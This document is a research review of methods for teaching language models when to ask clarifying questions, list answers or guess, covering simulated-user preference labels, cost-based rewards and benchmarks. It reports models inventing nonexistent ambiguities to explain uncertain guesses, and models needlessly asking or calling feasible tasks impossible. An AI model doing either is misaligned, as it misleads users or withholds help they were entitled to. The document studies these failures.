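1. Each user reads a clarifying question and writes a reply that fits the answer they expect.
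2. A second model reads the request, the question and the reply, and gives that user a final answer.
3. The user judges the final answer, which counts as right only if it matches the expected answer exactly.
4. The program averages these judgements, so a question's score is the share of users who got the right answer.
5. The direct answer goes to every user without a conversation, and its score is also the share of users it satisfies.
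6. In each pair, the response with the higher score is preferred. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer is preferred.

The model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.

Suppose three users ask when the queen became queen of England. One means Victoria, one Elizabeth II and one Anne. The direct answer "6 February 1952" is right only for Elizabeth II, so it scores 1/3. If the model instead asks which queen the user means, each user names theirs. If the model then gives all three the right date, the clarifying question scores 1 and is preferred to the direct answer.

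One of the trained models generated almost exactly this question in testing. It produced the expected dates for Victoria and Elizabeth II, but for Anne it produced 8 March 1702, while the recorded answer is 1 May 1707. The question would therefore score 2/3, still twice the direct answer's score. The model's date is arguably better, since Anne became queen of England in 1702 and queen of Great Britain in 1707.

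### Why a single reply is hard to rate

An example from Zhang, Knox and Choi's conference poster compares the usual ratings of single replies with ratings of whole conversations. Three annotators judge replies to "Who is the highest paid football player?" Two of them mean soccer and one means American football.

| Response | Annotators satisfied by the reply alone | Annotators satisfied after the conversation |
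|---|---|---|
| "Cristiano Ronaldo" | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| "Joe Burrow" | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Asks which sport | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Asks about the time period | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Annotators who see only the model's first reply prefer the one that names Ronaldo and rank both clarifying questions last. When they see the full conversation, they prefer the question about the sport. The question about the time period doesn't help, because every simulated user means the present and the model then names Ronaldo anyway. The direct answer gives the same result without the extra question, so it ranks higher. The model therefore learns from the labels both whether to ask and what to ask.

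Continuing the conversation would not be enough if developers then reduced the annotators' judgements to a majority view, as they often do. "Cristiano Ronaldo" and the question about the sport each satisfy a majority, so the two would tie and the direct answer would win. Averaging the judgements instead keeps that of the one annotator who meant American football.

### How the tie rule discourages questions

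An unambiguous request has one simulated user. A correct direct answer scores 1, and asking a question can't score higher. A question that leads to the same answer also scores 1, but the direct answer wins ties, so the model learns not to ask.

The tie rule has the same effect as a small penalty for asking a question. With *k* users, the scores of a question and a direct answer differ by at least 1/*k* unless they tie, so any penalty between 0 and 1/*k* would produce the same labels. In the three queens example, a penalty of 0.1 or 0.3 would change nothing. DPO also ignores the size of the difference, so it treats a question that satisfies one extra user out of ten the same as one that satisfies two extra users out of three.

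Training also favours the direct answer when both responses score 0, which happens if the model doesn't know the answer and no question helps. The direct answer is then wrong, but the model has no option to admit that it doesn't know.

Most of the training requests have only one simulated user, because the preference data come from Natural Questions, where only about 10% of the training questions have several distinct recorded answers. Some of those answers differ only in form. For example, the weight of a 2004 Chevrolet Cavalier is recorded as the same range in both kilograms and pounds, which would create two users who disagree about units. For the other 90% of requests, a clarifying question beats a direct answer only if it turns a wrong answer into a right one.

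### Scores for never asking, always asking and choosing

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three small base models: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Gemma (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They tested the models on 1,960 AmbigQA questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous and had 3.7 answers on average. GPT-4 simulated the users in the test and a smaller model simulated them in training, so that the trained models wouldn't simply adapt to one simulator.

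The scores are the F1 between a system's answers and the recorded ones. A system that asks a clarifying question gets credit for an answer only if it gives that answer to the right user.

| System | Requests on which it asks | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 100% | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, trained on ratings of single replies | 100% | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
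| Always asks, trained on full conversations | 100% | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, no preference training | 12–43% | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses, trained on full conversations | 56–61% | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

These models are far behind current ones, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing the preference labels. Both kinds of preference training started from the same model and compared the same candidate questions. Judging the questions by full conversations gave scores 4 to 6 points higher than judging them with a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. For Llama 3, training on the single-reply ratings produced slightly worse questions than no preference training.

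The systems that choose whether to ask do worse than the table suggests. Suppose a program sent a random 44% of the questions to the Llama 2 model that never asks and the rest to the one that always asks. It would ask as often as the choosing model but score 0.44 × 21.1 + 0.56 × 32.8 = 27.7 on average, compared with the choosing model's 24.3. By the same calculation, the random mixture also scores higher for Llama 3 and Gemma. The choosing model's decisions help a little, since replacing them with random ones lowered its score to 23.4. Its clarifying questions and direct answers are probably weaker because one small model has to learn to write both.

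Zhang, Knox and Choi also measured how often the models correctly decided whether to answer directly or ask a clarifying question. A model should answer directly only if the request is unambiguous and its first answer is right, and should ask otherwise. The models that could choose made the right decision 59% to 64% of the time, 4 to 7 points better than deciding at random while asking equally often. But the Llama 2 model that never asks got only about a quarter of the unambiguous requests right, so roughly a tenth of the test set would meet both conditions, and a model that always asked would score about 90%.

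The choosing models were right about 54% of the time when judged only on whether they asked about ambiguous requests and answered the others. Always asking would have scored 60%, because 60% of the test questions are ambiguous. The training therefore did little to teach the models to recognise ambiguity as annotators define it. Zhang, Knox and Choi don't regard this as a serious failing, since a clarifying question is useless if the model can't answer the request after the user replies.

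### Questions that draw out the answer

Asking helped about as much on unambiguous requests as on ambiguous ones. For Llama 2, the score on unambiguous requests rose from 25.4 for the model that never asks to 38.3 for the best one that always asks. On ambiguous requests, it rose from 16.8 to 28.2. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover correct answers in general.

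Their published examples suggest a less encouraging explanation. The simulated user knows the expected answer, and its reply can give part of it away. One request asks when the *Sea of Monsters* film came out. The model that never asks for clarification answered 26 March 2010. The other model asked whether the user meant the 2013 film or the 2022 one, and the user chose 2013. The model then gave the right date, 7 August 2013. In another example, the model asked which individual or organisation won the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize, which repeated the user's question. The simulated user's reply referred to "the individuals who won", and the model then named both winners instead of one.

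A filter discarded replies that contained the whole expected answer, but it let through hints such as a year or a plural. A real user who could give such hints often wouldn't need to ask. The simulated users in training also knew the expected answers, so the labels could reward questions for drawing out hints. Some of the gain on ambiguous requests may have come from hints too, and the reported scores don't separate the effect of hints from that of clarification.

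Another possible cause is how the models first learned to ask. Before the preference training, they imitated questions that GPT-4 had written to distinguish between several possible answers. Half of the answer sets came from AmbigQA's annotators and half from guesses by Llama 2, at least one of which had to be right. When the guesses for a question about whether the Red Army or the White Army won included both armies, GPT-4 invented an ambiguity, asking whether the user meant the Russian Civil War or a specific battle. Such examples teach a model to ask when it is unsure of a fact. Models trained on questions based on guesses scored 0.6 to 2.4 points higher than those trained on questions based on annotators' answers, even though the test used annotators' answers.

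### Equal votes and single answers

Every recorded answer gets one simulated user, however few people would want that answer. One training example is the question of who has the most Instagram followers in the world. The recorded answers are Cristiano Ronaldo, for people who mean an individual, and Instagram, for people who mean any account. With one user for each, answering "Cristiano Ronaldo" scores 1/2, while a clarifying question that separates the two readings can score 1. But if nearly all real users meant an individual, the model should probably answer without asking. The football example on the poster has two soccer fans and one American football fan, but each sport would get one user in the experiments.

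The method also can't favor a list of answers. A direct answer contains only one short answer, and each user checks for an exact match, so "Ronaldo in soccer, Burrow in American football" would satisfy none of them. If users could pick out the part they wanted, this list would tie with the best question and win under the tie rule.

Zhang, Knox and Choi acknowledge the restriction. They suggest that a response with several answers may sometimes be more appropriate "if there are only a few possible interpretations", and leave combining such responses with questions to future work. Berant and colleagues later trained policies that can also list readings.

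### Asking on a fixed share of requests

When a model that chooses when to ask for clarification does badly, it may have asked at the wrong time, asked the wrong question, or misused the reply. Zhang and Choi's *Clarify When Necessary* separates these failures by supplying the questions and replies. GPT-3.5 receives all the readings of a request and writes a question that distinguishes them, along with the reply for each reading. The system under test only has to decide which requests need a question.

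The system scores every request by how much a question is likely to help, and its budget lets it ask about only the top 10%, 20% or 30%. If it picked requests at random, a 10% budget would bring 10% of the improvement from asking about every request. A budget tests how well the system ranks requests, but not whether it stops asking when questions no longer help. With ten requests and a 30% budget, it asks three questions even if only one request is ambiguous, whereas with a penalty for each question it could ask just one.

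Zhang and Choi's own scoring method, Intent-Sim, also simulates several users for one request. The model writes a clarifying question, samples ten possible replies, and groups those that mean the same. The score is the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the replies are spread:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of replies in group *i*. In one example, the request is for the number of Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. Of the simulated replies, 80% mean awards she won and 20% mean nominations, so the entropy is 0.72 bits. For the translation of "There, on the trunk", 60% mean the back of a car and 40% a large storage box, which gives 0.97 bits. The system would therefore ask about the trunk first. Unlike the simulated users in the preference labels, these replies count in proportion to how often the model produces them, so a dominant reading lowers the score. The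 score still says nothing about whether the model knows the answer to each reading.

The results were modest. On trivia questions with GPT-3, the method achieved 49% of the available improvement with a 30% budget, but a simpler method that measures the spread of the model's answers did equally well. Across six combinations of model and task, which also covered translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another, it achieved 6% to 24% with a 10% budget, averaging about 14%. Zhang and Choi wrote in the abstract of their 2023 version that the method doubled the gain from random selection at this budget. That was true for only one of the six combinations, and they left the claim out of the published version's abstract.

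### What later work changed

Researchers have since paid more attention to models' knowledge. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, tested six newer models on AmbigQA with one hidden intent per question. By default, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3% of the questions. Replacing each ambiguous question with its clear version, as a perfect clarification would, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.1% to 68.7%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%, because that model often lacked the knowledge to answer either version.

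Baan and colleagues then showed each model ten of its own sampled answers and let it answer, ask for clarification or abstain. This improved accuracy on the questions the models still answered, but the models often couldn't tell an ambiguous question from a gap in their knowledge. Averaged over three prompts, 55% to 64% of the questions they asked about were ambiguous, depending on the model, compared with 58.5% of the whole dataset. Some models explained their conflicting guesses by inventing ambiguities, such as film adaptations that don't exist, much as GPT-4 did with the Red Army.

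*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) makes the decision to ask a question depend on what the model knows. One of its prompts tells a model to ask only if at least two readings have different answers and it can reliably give them, and to abstain if it can't reliably answer any reading. The preference labels come close to the first rule, since they prefer a question only if it leads more users to the right answer. They conflict with the second because, when every response fails, the tie rule selects a wrong direct answer.

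Even a well-timed question may not lead to a right answer. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) fine-tuned two small models on conversations about company finances. Before training, the models almost never asked about ambiguous requests. After training, they asked about roughly 70% of them, but when they asked, only 28% of one model's final answers and 18% of the other's were right. Su and Healey attribute this mainly to the models misusing the reply. The figures also include conversations in which the model asked about the wrong thing and so got no help from the simulated user.

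Zhang, Bao and colleagues extended the idea of judging a question by what happens later. Their training program builds a graph of possible conversations in advance. It scores each question partly by the final answers on the paths that follow, minus a penalty for each turn, so a question can score higher by making a later one more useful. Without this part of the score, coverage of the final answers fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on requests with an unclear goal and from 0.67 to 0.60 on vaguer ones.

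They also tested the trained models on AmbigQA, which wasn't in the training data. Gemma 3 asked for clarification on 34.4% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1.1% before training, and Qwen3.5 on 16.3%, also up from 1.1%. GPT-5.4, which didn't have this training, asked on 5.1%. The method looks further ahead in the conversation than Zhang, Knox and Choi's, but it doesn't account for users who mean different things by the same request, as theirs does, because each training request corresponds to a single complete query.

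## Choosing between guessing, listing and asking at a stated cost

Whether a user would rather answer a question or read a list depends on the situation. A driver using a voice assistant can answer a short question but can't skim five answers, while someone at a desk may prefer the list. If the reward uses fixed penalties for asking and listing, a developer who wants different behaviour has to retrain the model. Berant and colleagues, who built the Louisville task described at the start, instead state the penalties in the prompt and train a single model to adjust to them.

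### Prices for questions and words

The prompt gives the model two numbers, the question cost *α* and a price *β* for each word of the final response. The model can then guess with a direct answer, list several answers, or ask. Its reward is

*R* = accuracy − *α* × (number of questions) − *β* × (number of words in the final response).

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words the final answer shares with the recorded one. If a question raises the expected accuracy by *δ* points, asking beats a direct answer when

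*α* < *δ*.

If a list raises it by *δ* points and takes *m* more words than a direct answer, listing beats a direct answer when

*β* × *m* < *δ*.

In one example in the prompt, a user wants to know when the first Harry Potter came out in the US. The book came out in 1998 and the film in 2001. If both readings are equally likely and the model knows both dates, a guess has an expected accuracy of 50, and asking or listing both dates raises it to 100, so *δ* is 50. At a question cost of 20, asking is better than guessing because 20 is less than 50. A list takes about 15 words, 14 more than a guess. At 0.7 points a word, the extra words subtract 9.8 points, so listing is also better than guessing. At 5 points a word, they subtract 70, so guessing is better.

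Berant and colleagues train with costs of 0, 2 and 20 per question and 0.1, 0.7 and 5 per word. The table shows the best response to the Harry Potter question and its expected reward for each pair of costs.

| | Question costs 0 | Question costs 2 | Question costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word costs 0.1 | Ask (99.9) | List (98.5) | List (98.5) |
| Word costs 0.7 | Ask (99.3) | Ask (97.3) | List (89.5) |
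| Word costs 5 | Ask (95) | Ask (93) | Ask (75) |

Guessing never scores highest here because the model knows both dates. If it got each date right only a fifth of the time, a question would add 10 points instead of 50. At the highest stated costs, a guess would then earn 5 points, a question −5 and a list −55.

### A hidden intent that leaves room for lists

Training uses self-play, in which one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant. Both start as Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from 2024, and only the assistant is trained. Each episode runs like the Louisville conversation described earlier, and the simulated user receives one sampled reading. The user answers only what it is asked, and says it doesn't know when its reading doesn't settle the question. For example, a user who wants the British publication date of the first book can say "the book" when asked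 whether it means the book or the film, but says it doesn't know when asked whether it means the hardcover or the paperback.

If the assistant gives a list, the user picks out the part it needs. Suppose the list gives 1997 for the book in the UK, 1998 for the book in the US and 2001 for the film. A user that wants the UK book date passes on only "1997", and the grader awards full accuracy. Even though the task has one hidden intent, the list loses only the penalty for its words. The list's average accuracy over equally likely readings equals the share of readings it covers, which is the recall that Saparina and Lapata reward directly.

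The simulated user could spoil this by answering from its own knowledge. Its instructions forbid that, and the program discards an attempt if more than half the words in the user's final answer are missing from the assistant's response.

### Averaging over readings before choosing examples

Berant and colleagues use a training method called Reinforced Self-Training. They have the model attempt each task many times, then train it to imitate the good attempts, and they repeat this for three rounds. However, an attempt can score well by luck.

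Take the Louisville example at a question cost of 20, ignoring the charge for words. The model can't tell which team the user means, so it sometimes guesses the men's team and sometimes the women's.

| Response | User means the men's team | User means the women's team | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the men's count | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Guess the women's count | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Ask, then answer | 80 | 80 | 80 |

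If the program picked the best single attempt for each reading, it would pick a guess both times, because a correct guess earns 100 and asking earns 80. The model would learn to guess and earn 50 on average. A smaller penalty for asking wouldn't help, since a correct guess would still earn more as long as there was any penalty. More attempts wouldn't help either, because if the model guesses five times for one reading, at least one guess is right 97% of the time.

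The method therefore chooses in two steps. The program first groups the attempts by their sequence of actions, such as "answer" or "ask, then answer", and averages the reward of each sequence within each reading and then across readings. Answering averages 50 here and asking averages 80, so the program chooses asking. It then picks the best attempt for each reading from those that followed the chosen sequence. Luck can still affect which wording the model copies, but it has much less influence on whether the model learns to ask.

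Estimating these averages takes many attempts. The model can ask one question or none, then give a single answer or a list, which makes four possible sequences. With nine pairs of penalties there are 36 combinations, so 192 attempts leave about five for each, which is few for a model whose answers are often wrong.

The published algorithm could also undo part of this protection, because it discards attempts with very low accuracy (below 10 on AmbigQA) before it averages. A guess that gives the wrong team's count has an accuracy of 0, so it would be discarded, and the remaining guesses would average 100. If the program follows the published order, lucky guesses regain some of their advantage. They can't have regained all of it, because the trained model asked in 40% of its attempts at ambiguous AmbigQA questions, and it could ask without a penalty in only a third of episodes.

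### Scores on trivia and financial questions

Berant and colleagues tested the method on AmbigQA and on *PACIFIC* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2022), a set of questions about company reports. *PACIFIC* was built from complete questions that experts had already answered. Annotators with training in finance made some of these vague by leaving out one item. For example, they removed the words "lease and loan receivables" from a question about the average recorded investment in lease and loan receivables. Only the assistant sees the report, so the simulated user can't answer the questions by itself.

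The table shows results for ambiguous requests, averaged over the nine pairs of prices. The fixed strategies and the prompted models all use Gemma 2 9B without training. The last row for each dataset shows the trained model's result when the best sequence of actions is chosen in hindsight for each request and pair of prices.

| Dataset and model | Reward | Accuracy | Asks | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
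| AmbigQA, prompted | −34.5 | 16.2 | 66.8% | 63.9% |
| AmbigQA, prompted to reason first | −20.1 | 16.4 | 53.9% | 50.5% |
| AmbigQA, always guesses | 1.3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0% |
| AmbigQA, always asks | −9.6 | 16.3 | 100% | 0% |
| AmbigQA, always lists | −46.5 | 15.7 | 0% | 100% |
| AmbigQA, trained | 6.6 | 19.9 | 40.3% | 18.2% |
| AmbigQA, best in hindsight | 15.8 | 23.1 | 35.8% | 11.1% |
| PACIFIC, prompted | 11.5 | 55.3 | 18.0% | 47.2% |
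| PACIFIC, prompted to reason first | 33.0 | 50.0 | 16.5% | 16.2% |
| PACIFIC, always guesses | 42.4 | 52.3 | 0% | 0% |
| PACIFIC, always asks | 45.5 | 62.7 | 100% | 0% |
| PACIFIC, always lists | −21.4 | 54.6 | 0% | 100% |
| PACIFIC, trained | 54.3 | 65.7 | 42.9% | 14.6% |
| PACIFIC, best in hindsight | 65.2 | 73.9 | 43.5% | 14.1% |

The trained model scored higher than any prompted model or fixed strategy on both datasets. The prompted models did worse than guessing every time, mostly because they wrote too much. The published averages imply that the untrained model's lists on AmbigQA were about 32 words long. At 5 points per word, the penalty is 160 points, which is more than a perfect answer can earn.

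Asking helped much less on AmbigQA than on PACIFIC. It raised the untrained model's accuracy by 2 points on AmbigQA, so even at a question cost of 2 the gain only just matched the cost. On PACIFIC it raised accuracy by 10.5 points, which outweighs a cost of 2 but not 20. A small model answering trivia from memory often doesn't know the answer even after it learns what the user meant, whereas PACIFIC includes the answer in the material it gives the model.

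Better decisions explain only part of the improvement. On AmbigQA, the trained model beat constant guessing by 5.6 points of accuracy on ambiguous requests and 5.7 points on clear ones, where there was nothing to clarify. Training probably taught the model to give shorter answers that match the recorded ones more closely. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only to answer, which would have shown how much this contributed. The evidence for better decisions is stronger on PACIFIC, where accuracy rose by 13.5 points on ambiguous requests and 8.0 on clear ones.

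The model also learned to ask better questions. One PACIFIC table lists "Transition costs and project assets" twice, under current assets and under other assets, and the user asks in which year the figure was below 100 million. The trained model asked which category the user meant and gave the right year, 2020. The untrained model asked what "less than 100 million" meant, was told "Under 100 million", and answered 2018.

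An AmbigQA example is less convincing. Asked when Frontier took over Verizon's business in California, the trained model answered 1 April 2017 after a clarifying question. The recorded date is 1 April 2016, but the answer still scores about 67 for accuracy because two of its three words match.

### Following the price

The trained model asked less often as the question cost rose, and it listed less often and wrote shorter answers as the word price rose. Before training, the prompted model asked more often on AmbigQA as the question cost rose. When Berant and colleagues told this untrained model to calculate the expected rewards first, its rates of asking and listing hardly changed with the prices. They also tested the trained model at prices it had never seen in training, and its rates lay smoothly between those for the neighbouring prices.

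A simple rule could imitate some of this without training. Suppose the untrained model asked about every PACIFIC request when the question cost was 0 or 2 and guessed when it was 20. Its average reward on ambiguous requests would be about 48.7, compared with 42.4 for constant guessing and 54.3 for the trained model. On clear requests, however, its average reward would be about 2 points lower than for constant guessing.

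Telling a model in words when to ask gives less precise control than stating a cost for asking. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on AmbigQA with a simulated user who corrects wrong assumptions. With no guidance about ambiguity, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly answered at once. When the prompt told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it noticed ambiguity, its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns. Questions about things it had already asked or the user had already settled rose from 0.12 to 1.83, and accuracy fell slightly. A longer prompt, written after a review of 600 conversations, gave results between these two. Dutta and colleagues didn't state a cost for asking, so their results don't show whether a newer model could follow one without training.

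A score that includes costs can rank models very differently from accuracy alone. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) penalize everything the assistant writes, including its questions, whereas Berant and colleagues penalize only the words of the final response. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, identified the user's intent 74.5% of the time, close to GPT-4.1's 79.3%. But it took an average of 4.1 turns, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4.1, and its reward was −4.24, compared with 0.66, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1.

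### Free questions about clear requests

On clear requests, the trained model still asked questions in 26.5% of its attempts on AmbigQA and 20.6% on PACIFIC. It also listed several answers in 14.0% and 9.3%, respectively. Some of these responses may be mistakes, but the reward encourages others. When *α* is 0, the condition for asking becomes 0 < *δ*, so any apparent gain is enough to favor a question.

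With about five attempts per combination, that gain can easily be chance. If asking makes no difference to a clear request, "answer" and "ask, then answer" have the same true average, and asking will have the higher measured average about half the time. The choices made in hindsight show the same tendency, with a question chosen on 20.0% of clear AmbigQA attempts and 15.6% of clear PACIFIC ones. If the trained model asked about clear AmbigQA requests only when questions were free, it would have to ask in about four fifths of those episodes to reach an overall rate of 26.5%.

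A cost of exactly zero is unrealistic, because a user who has asked a clear question still has to read and answer another one. Always asking also lowered accuracy on clear requests before training, by 3.7 points on AmbigQA and 2.7 on PACIFIC. Replacing the zero with a small positive cost in training would break the ties in favour of a direct answer. After training, a developer can also get some of the benefit by stating a higher cost in the prompt.

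### When one reading is far more likely

The averaging step weights each reading, and the weight should be the probability that a user means it. AmbigQA doesn't include these probabilities, so Berant and colleagues weight every reading equally. Min and colleagues define a question's several answers as "equally plausible", but that doesn't measure how many people mean each one.

Suppose that 95% of real users mean the men's team and 5% mean the women's, and the model knows both counts. Guessing the men's team satisfies 95% of users, so asking can add only 5 points of accuracy. In training, half the simulated users mean each team, so the same guess satisfies 50% and asking can add 50 points. If each question deducts 10 points (0.1 on the earlier scale), asking scores 40 points higher than guessing in training but 5 points lower with real users, so the model learns to ask when it should answer.

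This error occurs at any question cost between 5 and 50. Training used costs of 0, 2 and 20. At 0 and 2, a question is worth asking even with the true weights. At 20, the model would ask and earn 80 points from real users, when a guess would earn 95. A less knowledgeable model makes the error at lower costs. If it gets each count right a fifth of the time, a question seems to add 10 points before its cost is subtracted but really adds 1, so the model wrongly asks at a cost of 2 and rightly guesses at 20.

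Equal weights can also distort the guesses. When the program chooses guessing, it adds the best guess for each reading to the training examples, so the men's count and the women's count appear equally often as answers to the same request. A model that copied this mixture exactly would satisfy half of the real users instead of 95%. The model's earlier training probably keeps it from matching the mixture that closely.

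The measured bias is smaller than in this example. Zhang and Choi also tested four versions of Llama 2 on AmbigQA. For three of them, clarification seemed more useful with equal weights than with readings sampled from annotators' original answers. The 13-billion-parameter base model gained 16.4 points with equal weights and 14.6 with sampled readings. The 7-billion-parameter base model gained less with equal weights (12.8 points) than with sampled readings (14.0). Equal weights bring in more of the rare readings, whose answers a model is less likely to know, so a clarifying question can add less.

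People take such probabilities into account. In situations like the bartender's, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave each participant some cases where customers almost certainly wanted one kind of option and others where both kinds were equally likely. When the full list was long, participants were more likely to name only one kind if there was a clear favourite.

Tests that weight every reading equally also can't show whether a model guesses what nearly everyone means or something hardly anyone does. Dutta and colleagues turned 1,142 AmbigQA questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading. A model that always opens with one answer can be right at first in only one conversation per question, or 31.3% of the total, whichever reading it picks. GPT-5.4 got through 31.8% of its conversations without a wrong assumption or a wasted question, and Claude Opus 4.6 through 30.5%. A well-informed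 model that always guessed would score about the same.

Ta and colleagues also sample readings equally, but they first remove requests where one reading "overwhelmingly dominates". This makes equal weights more realistic for the remaining requests, but a model trained on them would get no practice in answering ambiguous requests with an obvious reading without asking a question. Keeping those requests requires an estimate of how often people mean each reading. The formula can already use these estimates as weights, but the program adds one training example per reading regardless of weight, which would also have to change.

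## When one action satisfies every reading

The likelihood of each reading matters only if the readings call for different actions. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing models can tell when missing information makes no difference. Each task contains a gap or a conflict, and the model must decide whether to act anyway, ask about a preference, ask which objective to follow, or propose a change to the requirements.

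### The shared-action rule

For each possibility *r* that the request leaves open, let Γ(*r*) be the set of actions that would be acceptable if *r* were true. A possibility might be one way of completing a person's ranking, or one of several objectives the group might have. The rule looks at the actions that are in all of these sets:

*R* = Γ(*r*₁) ∩ Γ(*r*₂) ∩ …

- If *R* contains at least one action, the model should take an action from it.
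- If *R* is empty but every possibility has some acceptable action, the model should ask the question that decides between them.
- If no action meets the requirements, the model should propose the cheapest permitted change, together with an action that the change makes possible.

One action can satisfy every reading even when the readings have different sets of acceptable actions. In one meeting task, either T2 is the best slot or T2 and T4 tie for best, depending on a comparison that one participant left out. T2 is acceptable in both cases, so the model should book it. Claude Sonnet 5 asked for the comparison instead.

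The first part of the rule agrees with the earlier inequality, *c* < 1 − *p*, if *p* now stands for the probability that the model's best action is acceptable. A shared action makes *p* equal to 1, so asking isn't worthwhile for any positive *c*, whatever the prior over readings. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a question has no information value if the reply doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its authorization, or the value of its later actions. Since authorization counts, an agent that already knows the right action may still need to ask for permission.

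The second part is stricter than the inequality. If 99% of users would accept one action and 1% would need another, *R* is empty and the model must ask under the rule, though a guess would usually be better. This conflict doesn't arise in the tasks because they give no probabilities. They also don't let the model act first and have the user correct a mistake.

### One household, six requests

In an example from the paper, four residents must agree on one of four apartments. The table gives each resident's ranking, with 1 as the first choice.

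| Apartment | Rent | Commute (min) | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 36 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 39 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 18 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 7,000 | 52 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the household wants to make its least satisfied resident as happy as possible. Apartment 1 is best, because nobody ranks it below third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice. If the request omits whether Resident 1 prefers Apartment 1 or Apartment 3, the model should choose Apartment 1, which is best either way. If the request instead omits whether Resident 1 prefers Apartment 1 or Apartment 2, the model should ask them, because if they prefer Apartment 2, Apartment 1 becomes their last choice and Apartment 2 is best for the household.

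The next two requests give all the rankings but leave the objective open. In the first, the household wants either the lowest total of ranks or the most first choices. Apartment 4 wins on both, with a total of 8 and two first choices, so the model can choose it without knowing which objective applies. In the second, the household might instead want to protect the least satisfied resident, which favors Apartment 1, so the model should ask. Two of the three objectives favor Apartment 4, but the household never agreed to decide by a majority of objectives.

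The last two requests fix the rankings and the objective but add requirements. With a rent of at most 10,000 and a commute of at most 18 minutes, only Apartment 3 qualifies, so the model should choose it. With the rent limit at 7,000, no apartment qualifies, and asking about preferences wouldn't help. The model can propose raising the rent limit to 10,000, which allows Apartment 3, or the commute limit to 52 minutes, which allows Apartment 4. Both count as smallest changes, since each changes one requirement by just enough and the benchmark doesn't weigh money against time. The residents probably would weigh them, which is a good reason for the model to propose a change instead of making it.

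### Scoring both halves of a pair

These six requests form three matched pairs. Both requests in a pair have the same kind of gap or restriction, but only one needs a question or a change. A model that asks a question or makes a change whenever it sees a gap or restriction would get one request right in every pair but never both. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses a similar design for agents, pairing requests that have missing or ambiguous details with versions the agent should act on.

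Li and colleagues generated 1,440 such groups about choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects to people, and matching two sets of people so that no two would both prefer each other to their partners. Exact solvers computed the correct decisions. The table shows how often each model decided correctly on the same 720 groups, or 4,320 prompts.

| Model | Single decisions | All pairs | Preference pairs | Objective pairs | Requirement pairs |
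|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 92.2% | 82.6% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 95.8% | 70.7% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% | 81.4% | 56.4% | 91.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% | 79.4% | 43.8% | 87.9% |

GPT-OSS-120B's scores count 92 unfinished responses as wrong. GPT-6 Astra got all six decisions right in 65% of the groups.

Most errors were on tasks where the model could already act. These tasks accounted for 303 of GPT-6 Astra's 321 errors and 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551. GPT-6 Astra was wrong on 14% of these tasks and less than 1% of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were more evenly split, with 244 unnecessary interventions out of 367 errors.

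### Why models intervene without need

GPT-6 Astra made 131 of its 303 errors on requests with complete rankings, a fixed objective and requirements that it could meet. On those requests, it probably declared a feasible task impossible, so these figures reflect more than a habit of asking for missing information too often.

A model can also miss a shared action because the action is hard to find. All three stronger models did worse at allocating objects and matching people, which have many possible solutions, than at picking a meeting slot or an apartment. Object allocation alone accounts for 201 of GPT-6 Astra's errors. In a separate test with a harder kind of matching, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly called 5% to 10% of feasible requests impossible when each side had four people, and 95% to 100% when each side had six or eight.

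Another test listed the acceptable actions under each possibility, so the model didn't have to search for them. Claude Sonnet 5 then got 451 of 480 decisions right. All 29 errors were on the 30 tasks where several actions were acceptable under every possibility, and each time it asked about a preference instead of taking one of those actions. It seems to have treated the choice among acceptable actions as the user's to make. GPT-5.6 Terra made no errors on the same tasks, so not all language models have this weakness.

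The wording of the required answer changed the decisions too. Li and colleagues gave three models the same 2,160 tasks with three sets of instructions: the original prompt, one that spelled out every field of the answer, and one that also asked for evidence, such as an acceptable action under each possibility. The table shows the share of pairs with both decisions right.

| Model | Original prompt | Fields spelled out | Fields and evidence |
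|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.1% | 81.7% | 88.7% |

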